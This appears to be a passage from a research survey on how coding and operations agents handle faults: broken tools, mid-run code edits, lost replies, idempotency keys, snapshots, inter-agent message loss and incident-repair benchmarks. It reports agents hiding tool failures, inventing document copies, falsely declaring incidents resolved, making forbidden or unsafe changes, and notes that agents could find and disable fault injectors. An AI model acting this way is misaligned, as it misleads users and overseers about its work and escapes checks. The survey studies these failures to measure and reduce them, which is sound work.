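In the two download conditions, agents also created a false copy of the document in 22.3% and 45.0% of runs respectively. Runs counted as honest if the reply or file gave any hint that the content was invented, so these figures exclude labeled placeholders. GPT-5 never concealed that a file did not exist, but it did not mention that it had no download tool in 72.5% of runs. A model's honesty about one kind of failure therefore does not reliably predict its honesty about another.

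Guo and colleagues call this behavior deception, which they define as a final report that suggests more success than the trajectory supports, regardless of intent. The wording of the tasks also contributed, because many demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which leaves little room to mention a broken tool. In the three models tested both ways, removing the format requirement cut concealment by 22.5 to 40 points. Telling the agents not to guess and to report problems cut it by 33 to 48 points, but at least a quarter of the replies still hid the failure.

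In a 2026 conference presentation of the same work, Guo and colleagues added a tool for reporting failure, similar to the help tool in ImpasseBench. The tool reduced concealment of a broken file reader from 92.5% to 25.0%, and of a nonexistent file from 82.5% to 50.0%. It had much less effect when the download tool was missing (97.5% to 87.5%) or a similar file was available (52.5% to 45.0%), possibly because an agent with a substitute does not treat the failure as the end of the task. Coding agents often have a substitute, since they can write a stand-in for a missing module or test against a copy.

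These rates cover models from 2024 and 2025, and they don't show how much of the misreporting the faults caused, because every task had a fault. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found that even when nothing is broken, agents reviewing files mislead users about how much work they did. *AgentDecept* (2026) compares each of 477 task variants with a matched version that puts no pressure on the agent. Across nine models, misleading reports were concentrated in variants with orders from an authority and variants with corrupted tools or files. This suggests that broken tools make misreporting more likely, although rates varied substantially from model to model.

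### Code that changes during the run

A workspace can also go wrong without any error message. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) changed the code an agent was repairing while it worked. In real use, such a change might come from the developer, who shares the same files. The researchers analyzed a public collection of coding sessions and found that the user had changed the repository in 59% of them.

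Tan and colleagues had three models attempt each repair to find out which parts of the code matter for the fix. A separate agent then wrote a small edit there, seven lines long on average, that looked reasonable but conflicted with the task. An edit was accepted only if it left the bug unfixed when applied alone and broke the correct solution when combined with it. When the agent being tested reached that code, the harness applied the edit along with a message that presented it as the user's work. It could do this up to three times per run.

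The edits lowered the average success rate of nine models by 7.7 points on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder 480B lost 16.5. MiniMax M2.7 fell from third place to eighth. The measured losses are probably a little low, because in 6.4% of the runs no edit changed the code.

The interruption itself caused little of the drop. In a control with harmless edits, the average change across seven models was −0.1 points, compared with −7.2 for the same models with conflicting edits. In a second control, four models ran with the edits but without the message that the code had changed, and lost between 1.0 and 9.5 points. Adding the message did not consistently help.

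An edit made without a message to the agent is an implicit fault, like a tool that returns plausible but wrong data. The agent could have caught it by rereading the file or running a test. GPT-5.5 coped without being told, losing 1.0 point, which is within the normal variation between runs, but MiniMax M2.7 lost 9.5 points.

Tan and colleagues examined failed runs with the edits on tasks that the same model had solved without them. In 63.3% of these runs, the conflicting code was still in place at the end. Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, removed or revised the edit in 79% of its failed runs, but often replaced it with something that was also wrong. Running more tests did not clearly help. Among runs in which the agent acted against the edit, successful and failed runs both had a median of one test command afterwards. Success probably depends on whether the tests cover the changed behavior.

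Counting retained edits as failures is debatable, because a message attributed the change to the user, and an agent that leaves it in place may be respecting the user's decision. Often the best response would be to point out the conflict and ask, but the agents worked entirely through a shell and the test scored only the final code. The success rates therefore measure whether agents put the original task ahead of a later edit, which is not always what a developer wants.

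### Test cases built from bug reports

Experiments with injected faults can include only the failures that researchers thought of. *ABTest* (Dai, Openja et al., 2026) instead started from 400 failures that users had reported in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one report, a user asked Gemini CLI to move some files into a project folder. The agent replied that it had already moved them, then listed the folder and found that the move had not fully succeeded. It later said that it had lost the files, a claim that Dai et al. treat as made up. An agent can therefore falsely report failure as well as success, and a false report of lost files could lead a user to take drastic steps to recover them.

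Dai and colleagues extracted 47 patterns of work from these reports, such as running a command and then checking its output, and 128 kinds of action, such as moving a file or undoing a change. They combined patterns and actions that fit together into 647 test cases and ran them in a real repository. For example, an agent might have to run a command that creates two files, then undo its work, while a program checks whether anything is left behind.

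The researchers ran all the cases on Claude Code and Codex, each with two models, and on Gemini CLI with one. Automatic checks flagged 1,573 suspicious behaviors, and the researchers confirmed 642 of them by hand, or about one for every five runs. Of the confirmed behaviors, Gemini CLI had 175, Codex had 166 and 95 with its two models, and Claude Code had 119 and 87. The models were small and are now old (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku), so these counts are a poor guide to how the products behave today.

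The tools and the machine work normally in the test cases, so these do not inject a fault in the sense used so far. Dai and colleagues also left out reports about service outages and login problems, which cannot be reproduced inside a repository. ABTest shows that the products can go wrong in ordinary sequences of work, particularly when one step depends on state left by an earlier step. A preempted or disconnected agent has to deal with similar leftover state.

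Its precision was 40.8%, so about six in ten flagged behaviors were false alarms, even though the checks could use the commands, changed files and output of every run. The study did not measure how much faulty behavior the checks missed.

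## Experiments with crashes, lost messages and preemption

Leftover state is hardest to handle when the agent cannot tell whether it exists. Suppose the agent that fixed the crash on empty input asks the code host to open its pull request. The host creates the pull request, but the connection drops before the reply arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout.

### The lost-reply problem

The timeout fits three different histories. The request may have failed before the host acted on it, it may still be running, or the host may have finished the job and only the reply went missing. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, worked out where each response leads for four actions on software projects: creating an automated build workflow, an issue, a release and a review comment. For a pull request, the same reasoning gives these numbers of pull requests once everything has settled:

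| What the agent does | The request failed | The request is still running | The host acted, but the reply went missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a new request | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Assumes success and reports it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stops and reports that the outcome is unknown | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats the request with its original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sending a new request creates a duplicate in two of the three cases. GitHub refuses a second open pull request between the same two branches but accepts the same comment or issue twice. Assuming success leaves the user waiting for a review of a pull request that may not exist. Stopping avoids a false claim of success, but someone else then has to find out what happened.

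### Keys, ledgers and reconciliation

An idempotency key is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request. The host stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, the host returns the stored result without repeating the action. This works only if the host supports keys and the sender reuses the original one. In Liu and colleagues' simulated services, keys last 24 hours, so a later retry could repeat the action.

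If the agent's process dies, the key is lost unless the harness saved the request and its key before acting, as in Jarmak's design. Such a record, kept on storage that survives the process, is called a durable ledger. From an entry marked "in flight", a replacement process can determine that an action was under way but not whether it took effect, because the first process could have died just before or just after sending the request.

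The replacement can reconcile the entry by querying the host to find out whether a request with this key took effect. If it did, the replacement marks the entry as complete. If the host can confirm that the request failed and will not take effect later, the replacement sends it again. A plain "not found" is weaker evidence, since the original request may still be running or the host's search index may be out of date. If the host cannot give a definite answer and does not support keys, the entry stays unresolved.

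In the November 2026 study of these mechanisms, Xu built a runtime, the part of a harness that carries out tool calls, and selectively removed the mechanisms. Xu tested ten classes of fault, including crashes before and after an action took effect, lost replies, repeated requests and failed writes to the log. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and 7,513 on Linux, including 4,000 controls without faults on each. The table gives the counts for each platform, using only trials where Xu could confirm what happened.

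| Runtime | Repeated actions | Ambiguous outcomes after a crash | Actions that took effect with no record of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 170 |
| Three simpler versions (each) | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Full version without the ledger | 0 of 300 | 0 of 100 | 170 of 170 |
| Full version without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

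Without reconciliation, the key still prevented every duplicate, but the runtime never determined whether its action had worked. Without the ledger, the runtime recovered in 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full version. Xu removed several related functions along with the ledger, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

In follow-up trials with lost or delayed replies, the simpler runtimes repeated 66 of 100 actions. The other 34 were changes to a case's status, which the target accepted only if the case still had the expected earlier status. A check like this, similar to GitHub's rule on pull requests, can therefore prevent some duplicates without an idempotency key.

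The full runtime completed about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one (42 against 319 on Linux and 3 against 21 on Windows). On Windows, the median action took about 91 milliseconds longer, a small delay for an agent that waits seconds for each model reply. The full runtime also does not mark an action as complete until it has saved evidence. When Xu made those writes fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. In 25 of 200 comparisons, the simplest runtime finished correctly while the full one did not, even though the full runtime's action had taken effect exactly once.

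Xu replayed recorded model replies in every trial, so the study tests the runtime and not the model's judgment. The Windows and Linux results agree closely, but they come from the same 24 constructed cases and the same code, so they are not independent replications.

The target was a test database on the same machine as the runtime, so a lost reply only approximates a real network partition. Xu's runtime could query the database as soon as it restarted. In a partition, that query would also fail, and other people or agents could change the target before the connection was restored.

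### When the model has to decide

When the harness has no such machinery, the model has to decide what to do about a timeout. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on tasks such as announcing a release, billing customers and rolling out a service. Li simulated all the services and graded 25,930 runs against a ledger of what each service had really done. The strongest models produced duplicates at very different rates, depending on what had happened to the request:

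| What happened | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The action took effect, but the reply went missing | A timeout or error | 0.5% |
| The request was still running | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | A success message | 74% |

In the missing-reply case, these models checked the service before retrying and found the action already done. Weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of runs. Each task ended with an instruction to perform every action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, weaker models made more duplicates and the strongest were unaffected.

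Checking fails when the request is still running, and Li proves that a better model cannot fix this by checking more carefully. An agent that always finishes the job within ten minutes when its request has failed must resend the request within those ten minutes. If the original request is only slow and takes effect after 15 minutes, every check before then looks the same as if it had failed, so the agent resends it and the service carries out both. Waiting helps if the agent knows the longest time a request can take, but none of Li's services documented a limit. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour per run did worse than using keys.

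Li then changed the services so that every write accepted a key. With no other change, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried. The verify-before-retry wrapper in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) also produced far fewer duplicates than blind retries, but a wrapper that only checks has the weakness that Li identifies in the proof.

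Codex, GitHub's Copilot CLI and another production harness gave almost the same results as a minimal harness running the same model. But when the software between the agent and the service silently retried failed calls, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Retries clear most transient faults in a read or a test run, but they are therefore dangerous for actions that are not idempotent.

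In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete. These reports are false successes, because the instructions were to perform each action once. Many would not count as overclaims, because an agent that receives a single success message has no evidence in its trajectory that the service acted twice.

None of Li's tasks involved editing code. Liu and colleagues' four software actions are closer to a coding agent's work, although each test was a single decision with the model's reasoning switched off. After a timeout, the prompt contained the original key and sometimes a second, invalid one. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the original key in all 40 decisions under every wording. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 when the prompt labeled the invalid key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". In that condition,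 Luna retried with the wrong key 11 times and left the problem unresolved 19 times. A harness that fills in the key itself would avoid this risk.

### When every call succeeds

A workflow can also fail when each call does what the agent asked. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

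They describe eight such anomalies. Three come from acting while an outcome is unknown. Retrying can duplicate an effect, and assuming success can leave a required one missing. The third is an orphaned compensation. A compensation is an action that undoes an earlier one, such as a refund, and it is orphaned if the agent refunds a payment that may never have gone through. The other five can occur even when every reply arrives:

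| Anomaly | What goes wrong | An illustration from software work |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompensated residue | An abandoned workflow leaves something behind | The agent gives up on a fix but leaves its pull request open |
| Premature externalization | An action takes effect before the workflow has settled | The agent announces a release that a failing test then blocks |
| Contaminated speculation | Surviving work depends on work that does not survive | One agent builds on a branch that another agent deletes |
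| Conflicting externalization | Two runs change the same thing independently | Two agents publish incompatible updates to the same file |
| Phantom compensation | Someone reacts to an action before the agent undoes it | A user installs a package that the agent then withdraws |

A key would not prevent any of these five, because it protects only a single request. Some are also beyond what any harness can fix. If the agent's process dies after merging a change but before publishing the package, only the merge is complete. Both services would have to support a shared commit procedure to make the two actions succeed or fail together.

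Trofimov and Novikov's argument is theoretical, and they did not measure how often agents cause these anomalies. They did examine what information MCP tools give agents about retries. MCP lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool, one of which means that repeating a call is safe. The hints cannot specify an idempotency key, a way to check an earlier request or a way to undo it. Of 98,291 tools on public servers, 26% had no hints. That share rises to 47% without one publisher, which supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every hint. The researchers did not call any of the tools, so some may handle retries safely even though their hints don't indicate it.

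### Messages between cooperating agents

When several agents share a job, messages between them can also be lost. The October 2026 study *When Messages Go Wrong* used 100 tasks, including bug repairs from SWE-bench, and three ways of organizing a team. In the sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, whose results pass through a verifier to an agent that makes the final decision. In the hierarchical team, a supervisor delegates the work and checks the results. The flat team is the sequential team with an added link that sends the worker's results directly to the final agent.

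The faults removed, delayed, shortened or altered a message, or replaced it with an old one. Of all the faulted runs, 80.2% failed. The flat team succeeded in 53.0% of its faulted runs, the sequential team in 3.3% and the hierarchical team in 3.2%. Of the tasks they had solved without faults, the sequential and hierarchical teams failed about 97% when faults were injected, and the flat team failed 37% to 62%, depending on the model.

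Nearly all of the flat team's advantage came from faults in the last handoff, where the extra line still carried the worker's results. When the original request to the worker was lost, all three teams did about equally badly. Switching to the flat team rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching models rescued at most 4.5%. This comparison favors the flat team, because the main experiment never broke its extra line. In a smaller test where the fault reached every line, the flat team completed none of 18 runs.

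On the SWE-bench tasks, the flat team's success rate was 79% to 100% when the final handoff was missing, but zero when a request or tool result was missing. Shortening a message caused every run to fail, while altering its wording caused only 3% to fail. A successful run had to provide the supporting evidence as well as the answer, so a failed run could still contain a correct fix.

About one failure in five was silent, meaning that the team accepted the damaged message and carried on. The study could determine this for 8,335 failures:

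| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Meaning altered | 26.3% |
| Old message replayed | 10.0% |
| Request to the worker lost | 2.3% |
| Final handoff lost or too late | 0% |

As with tool calls, a fault is harder to notice when the message is still readable. Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% for those two faults, but did little for incomplete or altered messages, where the receiving agent had to check the evidence and fetch it again from an undamaged source.

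Jia and colleagues injected other message faults in MAS-FIRE, such as sending an agent's message back to it in a loop or delivering one message many times. They found that stronger models were more vulnerable to corrupted instructions because they followed the instructions more strictly.

The main experiment in *When Messages Go Wrong* damaged one chosen message at a time. In its low-level trials, a temporary partition could appear to the agents as an ordinary timeout. These faults are milder than a longer partition, which would block every message across the broken link and could leave two groups of agents making conflicting changes.

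### Restarting from a snapshot

A harness can save a source-only checkpoint, such as a Git diff of the code changes, so that a preempted run can resume. It can also save a full snapshot, which adds other files, memory and running programs.

Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, compared restoring a full sandbox snapshot with restoring only the Git diff, on a repair task whose progress sat in a database outside the repository. They saved a half-finished sandbox and gave new agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 up to 200,000 tokens each to finish. Agents that started from the full snapshot succeeded in four of five attempts. Agents with only the Git diff failed all five, as did agents that started from scratch. In the one failure with a snapshot, the database was intact, but the new agent started a server and marked the task complete without applying a remaining database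 change.

They designed that task to need the database. On five existing command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, with equal token budgets, fresh retries succeeded in 17 of 25 attempts and restarts from snapshots succeeded in 6. The snapshots came from runs that were heading for failure, so they preserved mistakes as well as progress. Each agent that started from a snapshot also lacked the earlier conversation and had to work out what its predecessor had been doing. One used about 190,000 tokens, compared with 90,000 for a successful fresh attempt. Resuming a preempted run might work better, because its work so far may be sound and the harness may have saved the conversation. Graviet works for Daytona, which supplied the snapshot system, so commercial interest doesn't explain the poor result.

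Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *RippleCP*, measured how much time checkpoints save by driving coding agents to the same failure with and without a checkpoint, then letting them recover. Across 106 recovery runs on 12 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, checkpoints saved an average of 49 seconds per task. A first checkpoint protected 157 seconds of work and saved 100 seconds, while a second, one step later, protected 42 more seconds of work but saved no time. A recovering agent doesn't repeat its old steps exactly, so the amount of work in a checkpoint is a poor predictor of the time it will save.

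Even a full snapshot covers only the sandbox. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) reviews several snapshot systems and finds that none of them saves the state of outside services or lasting effects on them. If the harness restores a snapshot from before the agent opened its pull request, the pull request still exists, but the agent has no memory of it. The ledger therefore has to be stored outside the snapshot, or restoring the sandbox will erase the record of the pull request.

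### Tearing down a sandbox on purpose

*TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) deliberately removes sandboxes to free memory while agents wait for the model, and rebuilds them when the agents need them again. It removes a sandbox only between actions, after the last command and everything it started have ended. The conversation must be stored outside the sandbox, and all files the agent still needs must be in designated folders. The next command must not need a background server, an open connection or an interactive shell session.

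The system stops new actions, checks the conditions, copies the files to durable storage and saves a recovery record, in that order. It destroys the sandbox only if all of these steps succeed. If rebuilding fails later, the agent must wait while the system tries again from the saved record.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with live coding agents on SWE-bench tasks. The conditions held at 93.4% of the points between actions. The system made about 397 teardowns per experiment, each taking roughly two seconds, and the agents solved about as many tasks as they did without the system. This is good evidence that a sandbox can be torn down and recreated during a repair, but a scheduler that preempts a machine may not wait for a command to finish or leave time to copy files. DeepSeek's sandboxes avoid this problem because they survive when the scheduler preempts a training job.

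In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) killed a worker without warning while it was waiting for the model's reply. The replacement resumed from the saved first stage, and the system rejected a reply addressed to the killed worker and recorded the task as complete only once. But this was a single run of a simple arithmetic task under human supervision, and the worker was not changing an outside system when it was killed.

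Reports from users are less encouraging. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects 128 public reports of how agent harnesses and runtimes recovered in real use. Only 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure. Resuming from a checkpoint fully recovered the run in one of 27 reports. Users have more reason to write about a recovery that went wrong, so the true success rate is probably higher. Hapuarachchi also found that no harness offered compensation for actions in outside systems.

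### The missing test for coding agents

The snapshot, checkpoint and teardown experiments used coding agents, and the message study included bug repairs, but none of them broke the connection to a code host during an action. Li used coding harnesses for other work, and neither Xu nor Zhao and Zhao had agents edit a repository.

Jarmak describes a test that would fill the gap by killing the worker after an outside action succeeds but before the harness records it. In the example of the crash on empty input, the test would kill the process just after the host opens the pull request. The replacement worker should return the result if an earlier record of it exists, end up with the same single pull request, or stop and report that the outcome is unknown. An oracle would then count the pull requests on the host and compare the count with the agent's final message.

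## Experiments in live systems with injected faults

In the experiments below, researchers break a running service and have an agent diagnose and repair it, work that engineers call site reliability engineering (SRE). Several of the studies test coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. These studies also provide some of the best counts of one kind of false success, in which an agent declares an incident resolved while the service is still failing.

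### Building the testbed

These testbeds mostly run on Kubernetes, software that runs programs in containers across a group of machines and restarts them when they crash. Its basic unit is the pod, one or more containers that run together. Researchers install an application made of many small services, such as an online shop with separate services for the cart, checkout and payments, and a load generator simulates customer traffic. A fault injector then breaks something, and an oracle checks whether the application recovers.

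*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) connects agents through MCP to the application's metrics, logs and request traces and lets them run commands on the cluster. The agent makes two submissions. The first is a written diagnosis, which a language model grades using nine yes-or-no questions. The model's verdicts matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. The second submission signals that the agent has finished the repair, and a program then checks the state of the system.

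The injector has to be hidden from the agent, because in two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, it ran as an ordinary pod that an agent could find and disable. The oracle also has to check more than alerts. Clark and colleagues note that a script that only restarts pods can pass eight of ITBench's 18 repair problems, because restarting clears the alert without fixing the defect.

### One network fault from injection to verdict

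*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) describes a testbed that can inject network policies, the Kubernetes rules for which pods may exchange traffic. An injected policy could, for example, block all traffic into a shop's payment service. According to *Pod network partition*, documentation from the software vendor Harness, a policy with no target blocks all traffic in the chosen direction, which can include the lookups that services use to find one another.

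The payment program keeps running, but requests from the checkout service time out, so customers see errors. An agent that follows the request traces can work out that the payment service is unreachable. Restarting its pods does not help, because the network policy blocking traffic applies to the new pods too. The agent has to remove or correct the policy.

Two sets of conditions, written before the run, decide the verdict. One defines a repair, for example that checkout errors stay below 1% for two minutes. The other defines new damage, such as another service going down. Odmark and colleagues combine them with the agent's diagnosis into a score from 0 to 1:

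| Part of the score | Weight | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 0.20 | The agent identifies a fault within the time limit |
| Diagnosed | 0.30 | The agent picks the correct category of cause (a closely related one earns 35% of this part) |
| Fixed | 0.30 | All the conditions for a repair hold at the end |
| No regressions | 0.20 | None of the conditions for new damage occurred |

An agent that explains the policy correctly but declares the incident resolved without removing it would score 0.70, even though payments would still fail. The study's average scores of about 0.8 therefore do not mean that the agent fixed 80% of the faults. The oracle also has a setting that counts a condition as met when its data source is unreachable. This helps on a test cluster without monitoring, but it could pass a repair without evidence.

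Odmark and colleagues used the testbed to find out whether reports of past incidents help an agent with new ones. Their results show that such experiments need many runs. For a fault that limited a service's processor time, the reports seemed to raise the score by 0.17 with three runs per condition. With 20 runs the gain was 0.09, and with 40 the score was 0.03 lower with the reports than without.

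### Ninety problems with background noise

SREGym has 90 problems. Clark and colleagues took 34 from earlier benchmarks, wrote 43 similar ones and added 13 of new kinds, such as disk errors and faults that interact. They also injected noise, which they defined as brief disturbances unrelated to the main fault, such as another pod crashing. Every five minutes, two randomly chosen kinds of noise ran for two minutes each.

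In one of the interacting problems, a service waits only 50 milliseconds for each reply and retries up to 30 times. It copes with heavy traffic until a short burst of processor load slows some replies. The retries then keep the service overloaded after the burst ends, which engineers call a metastable failure. An agent looking for what is still broken will find no crashed program.

Clark and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and Stratus, an agent built for SRE. They ran each problem three times with a 30-minute limit. The last three columns show the share of runs in which the agent both diagnosed and repaired the fault.

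| Agent and model | Diagnosed | Repaired | Both | Both, with noise | Both, new kinds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% | 28.2% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% | 17.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% | 10.3% |

The paper's headline difference of "up to 40%" is between kinds of failure, not between agents. Codex, for instance, succeeded in 57.8% of runs on the problems from earlier benchmarks and 15.4% on the new kinds. The largest gap between agents in overall success without noise was 33 percentage points, and changing the model behind Stratus accounted for 27 of them.

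The results for the new kinds come from only 39 runs per agent. Claude Code's success rate on them was 28.2% without noise and 48.7% with it. Noise is unlikely to help, so chance alone could probably produce a difference of 20 points.

Noise lowered the diagnosis rate of every agent, by 2 to 11 points. Agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause, and some found evidence of the real cause and then dismissed it. No agent identified both parts of a metastable failure. In one run, Codex found the resource limit that made the service vulnerable but mistook the other fault for a side effect. When the fault was a failing disk, agents blamed the application's error handling.

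Agents repaired the service in 68% to 89% of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one. In a live system, an agent can see that its first repair did not work and try another. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) graded the choice of recovery action against lists of valid and invalid plans, and found that methods chose an invalid action for 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents. The faults differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the idea that feedback from the system helps agents.

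An agent that makes the second submission is in effect claiming that the service works again, so the rate of failed repairs is an upper limit on the rate of false claims. Without noise, Claude Code failed to repair the service in 24.4% of runs and Codex in 36.3%. Some of these runs may have reached the time limit with no submission, but Clark and colleagues do not report how many did.

### Continuous operation

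In SREGym, the agent knows from the start that something is wrong. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead put the agent in charge of an application for about 90 minutes while around 60 faults arrived, many overlapping. Every two minutes the agent received the history of alerts and its own saved notes, and had up to 110 seconds to act. Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes before the testbed removed it.

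The catalog has 700 faults across three applications: 224 code bugs, 203 configuration bugs and 273 disruptions such as an unreachable service. Many of the bugs arrive as ordinary software updates that pass the service's tests. In one update, a new price check ignores cents, so the shop rejects anything that costs less than a dollar. An agent can undo such an update or write a fix.

Tian and colleagues validated these changes on a live deployment by comparing the five minutes before each change with the five minutes after it. An error message specific to the fault had to appear only after the change, and the application had to keep serving requests. The change also had to cause at least four server errors a minute, ten new error log entries a minute, or a restart. For code changes, the researchers confirmed that the deployed program contained text from the patch. For configuration changes,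 they restored the setting and repeated the test. They also checked that the testbed could undo the fault. They tested each fault alone, so other faults may hide its symptoms during a full run.

For each fault, the agent earns a third of a point for each stage it completes in order: linking the fault to the right alerts, locating its cause, and repairing it before the testbed does. The table shows four of the ten methods. Runbook is a script with no model, and Keep-agent combines alert-grouping rules with one model call each time it runs.

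| Method | Model | Linked to alerts | Located | Repaired | Failed or slow requests, relative to no action | Score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 92% | 41.3 |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 85% | 31.3 |
| Runbook | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 111% | 33.5 |
| Codex | Kimi K2.5 | 23.1% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 132% | 8.1 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 86% | 20.4 |
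| Claude Code | Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 5.0% | 0% | 103% | 13.4 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 81% | 14.3 |

No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults, possibly in part because of the tools agents received. The fault catalog includes a network policy that isolates a service, but none of the 19 tools deletes a network policy, so an agent could apparently find this fault but not remove it. Clark and colleagues make a related criticism of testbeds that inject symptoms such as dropped packets, where the only repair is to stop the injector.

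Time and load probably matter more. A simple ReAct agent repaired half the faults in runs with five faults, 18% in runs with ten, and 0.6% in full-length runs. Each fault in the shorter runs also stayed in place until the end, so the agent had longer to fix it. In one full-length run, Claude Code identified the service with a bad software image, but then tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the testbed rejected. It reached the right remedy, a rollback, two minutes before the testbed removed the fault, too late for the rollback to take effect.

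Figures above 100% in the table are only weak evidence that the agent left users worse off than if it had done nothing, because the measure is noisy. It compares each run with a single recording in which no agent acted. ORBIT, another of the ten methods, never executed a repair but scored 93% and 99%. Claude Code with GPT-5.6 Luna repaired nothing and scored 81%. OpsMem, a diagnosis method, scored 124% with Kimi K2.5 after only five actions in three runs.

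Agents in SRE-Marathon also report the status of each incident, but Tian and colleagues do not count how many incidents the agents wrongly marked as resolved. Runbook marks an incident resolved if its scripted action succeeded, without checking the service. Only four of its 179 actions reached a fault that was later repaired, so many of its "resolved" labels were probably wrong.

### Incidents declared resolved too early

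*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) does count such claims. It tested ten models in coding harnesses such as Codex and Claude Code on 20 repair tasks, in 3,000 trials of up to an hour each. After the agent finishes, the oracle measures the service under continuing traffic for three minutes. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts, and checks that the agent made only permitted changes and left protected data intact. Missing evidence counts as a failure. The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed about 64% of its trials.

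Of 1,948 failed trials, 317 ran out of time or steps. That leaves about 1,630, more than half of all trials, in which the agent declared the work complete and the oracle disagreed. (The paper's table of passes implies 1,861 failures, so these counts are approximate.) A failed trial can appear in more than one row here:

| What the oracle found | Failed trials |
|---|---|
| The injected fault or its damage was still there | 809 |
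| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The service was still outside its normal range when the agent declared it repaired | 756 |
| The agent had changed something it was not permitted to change | 448 |

The 756 are the clearest false successes, because requests were still failing or too slow when the agent finished. Tasks with several faults produced many others. In 595 trials on these tasks, agents carried out only part of the reference repair, yet they declared the repair complete in 549 of them. Only 15 of the 595 passed, so at least 534 of the declarations were false.

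In 672 of 1,638 trials, the agent did everything in the reference repair and still failed. In 340 of these, the only problem was that the service had not recovered, often because a backlog was still draining or the fault had left duplicate records behind. A live service can need several minutes or further cleanup before a correct repair shows, whereas a hidden test of a code fix normally gives the same result whenever it is run.

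In 329 other trials, the agent failed a safety check, sometimes by undoing its own fix. In 38 trials, it fixed a limit on database connections and later raised it past the safe maximum. In 145, it moved a maintenance job to another unsafe time. These trials are better evidence of damage caused by repairs than the user figures in SRE-Marathon are.

Fu and colleagues also built an unrepairable version of one task, in which a hidden process reintroduced the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported the fault resolved after a test write succeeded in the gap before the fault returned. These reports are false successes but not overclaims, because each trajectory shows a passing check. Repeating the check for a few seconds would have revealed the fault.

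Other studies report similar findings. Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* analyzed 310 trajectories from ITBench and found that incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure. *InfraBench* (2026) tested 18 configurations on infrastructure tasks and found that agents often restored a service but left later obligations unresolved.

### The agent's own connection and machine

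All these testbeds try to keep the agent running normally. Fu and colleagues rerun trials in which the harness or testbed failed, and Odmark and colleagues exclude runs that the testbed spoiled. This is the right way to measure skill at repair, but it can discard the runs in which something disrupted the agent. SREGym's noise also leaves out partial network partitions, in which only some machines lose contact.

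In a real outage, the policy that isolates the payment service might also cut off the agent's access to metrics or the cluster's controls. The agent would then have to decide whether its last command took effect, as in the lost-reply problem, while the service was still failing.

SRE-Marathon comes closest to testing this, because it stops any agent process that runs longer than 110 seconds and starts a new one at the next turn. ORBIT keeps a durable ledger for such restarts, but it never executed a repair, so there was nothing to recover.

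## Benchmarks that check agents' claims of success

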